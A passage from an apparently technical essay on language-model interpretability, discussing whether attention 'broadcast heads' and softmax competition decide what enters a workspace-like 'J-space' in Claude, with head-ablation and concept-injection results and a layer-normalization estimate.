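where $h_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_V$ is the matrix that produces values, $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the result back, and $a_{ij}$ is the softmax weight. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads whose $W_O W_V$ amplifies J-lens vectors and copies them faithfully, and called the top 1 percent "broadcast heads". The softmax weights don't enter into either measure. With the same two matrices, a head would get the same scores if its weights came from a sigmoid or were all equal.

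When the team switched off the broadcast heads, 67 percent of the top 25 words in the readout stayed in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86 percent when the team switched off randomly chosen heads. The most likely next word changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. In another test, the team added a concept's J-lens vector to the user's message and asked Claude what thought it detected. Claude named the concept 54 percent of the time with all its heads working and 9 percent of the time without the broadcast heads.

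Attention heads therefore help spread J-space content between positions. But switching off a head removes both its weights and values, so the experiment can't show whether competition between positions decides what enters the J-space. Butlin and colleagues add that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only fragments of the J-space.

Two further results suggest that the values matter more here than the attention weights. J-space directions connect strongly to the matrices that produce and write out values, and more weakly, though still above chance, to those that produce queries and keys. Gurnee and colleagues also built a version of the lens that treats the attention weights as fixed. This version worked about as well as the original for finding intermediate concepts, and its vectors sometimes had larger effects on the model's answers. Researchers can therefore trace what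 a model is disposed to say largely without considering how its attention weights would change.

None of this rules out softmax competition. J-space content could influence where heads attend through its weaker connections to queries and keys, much as Desimone and Duncan's template biases the competition between stimuli. A head that favours recent words could also explain why only the last few words of an unrelated list stay in the J-space. But finding workspace-like representations does not show that attention weights select their content, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

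Layer normalization could also contribute some competition, because it rescales the whole residual stream, so strengthening one content weakens the others. This effect is probably small for the J-space. If the J-space part makes up 10 percent of the vector's squared length and then doubles in strength, the squared length rises by 30 percent. Normalization then shrinks everything else by about 12 percent, which is far too little to explain how a single colour displaced a list of animals.
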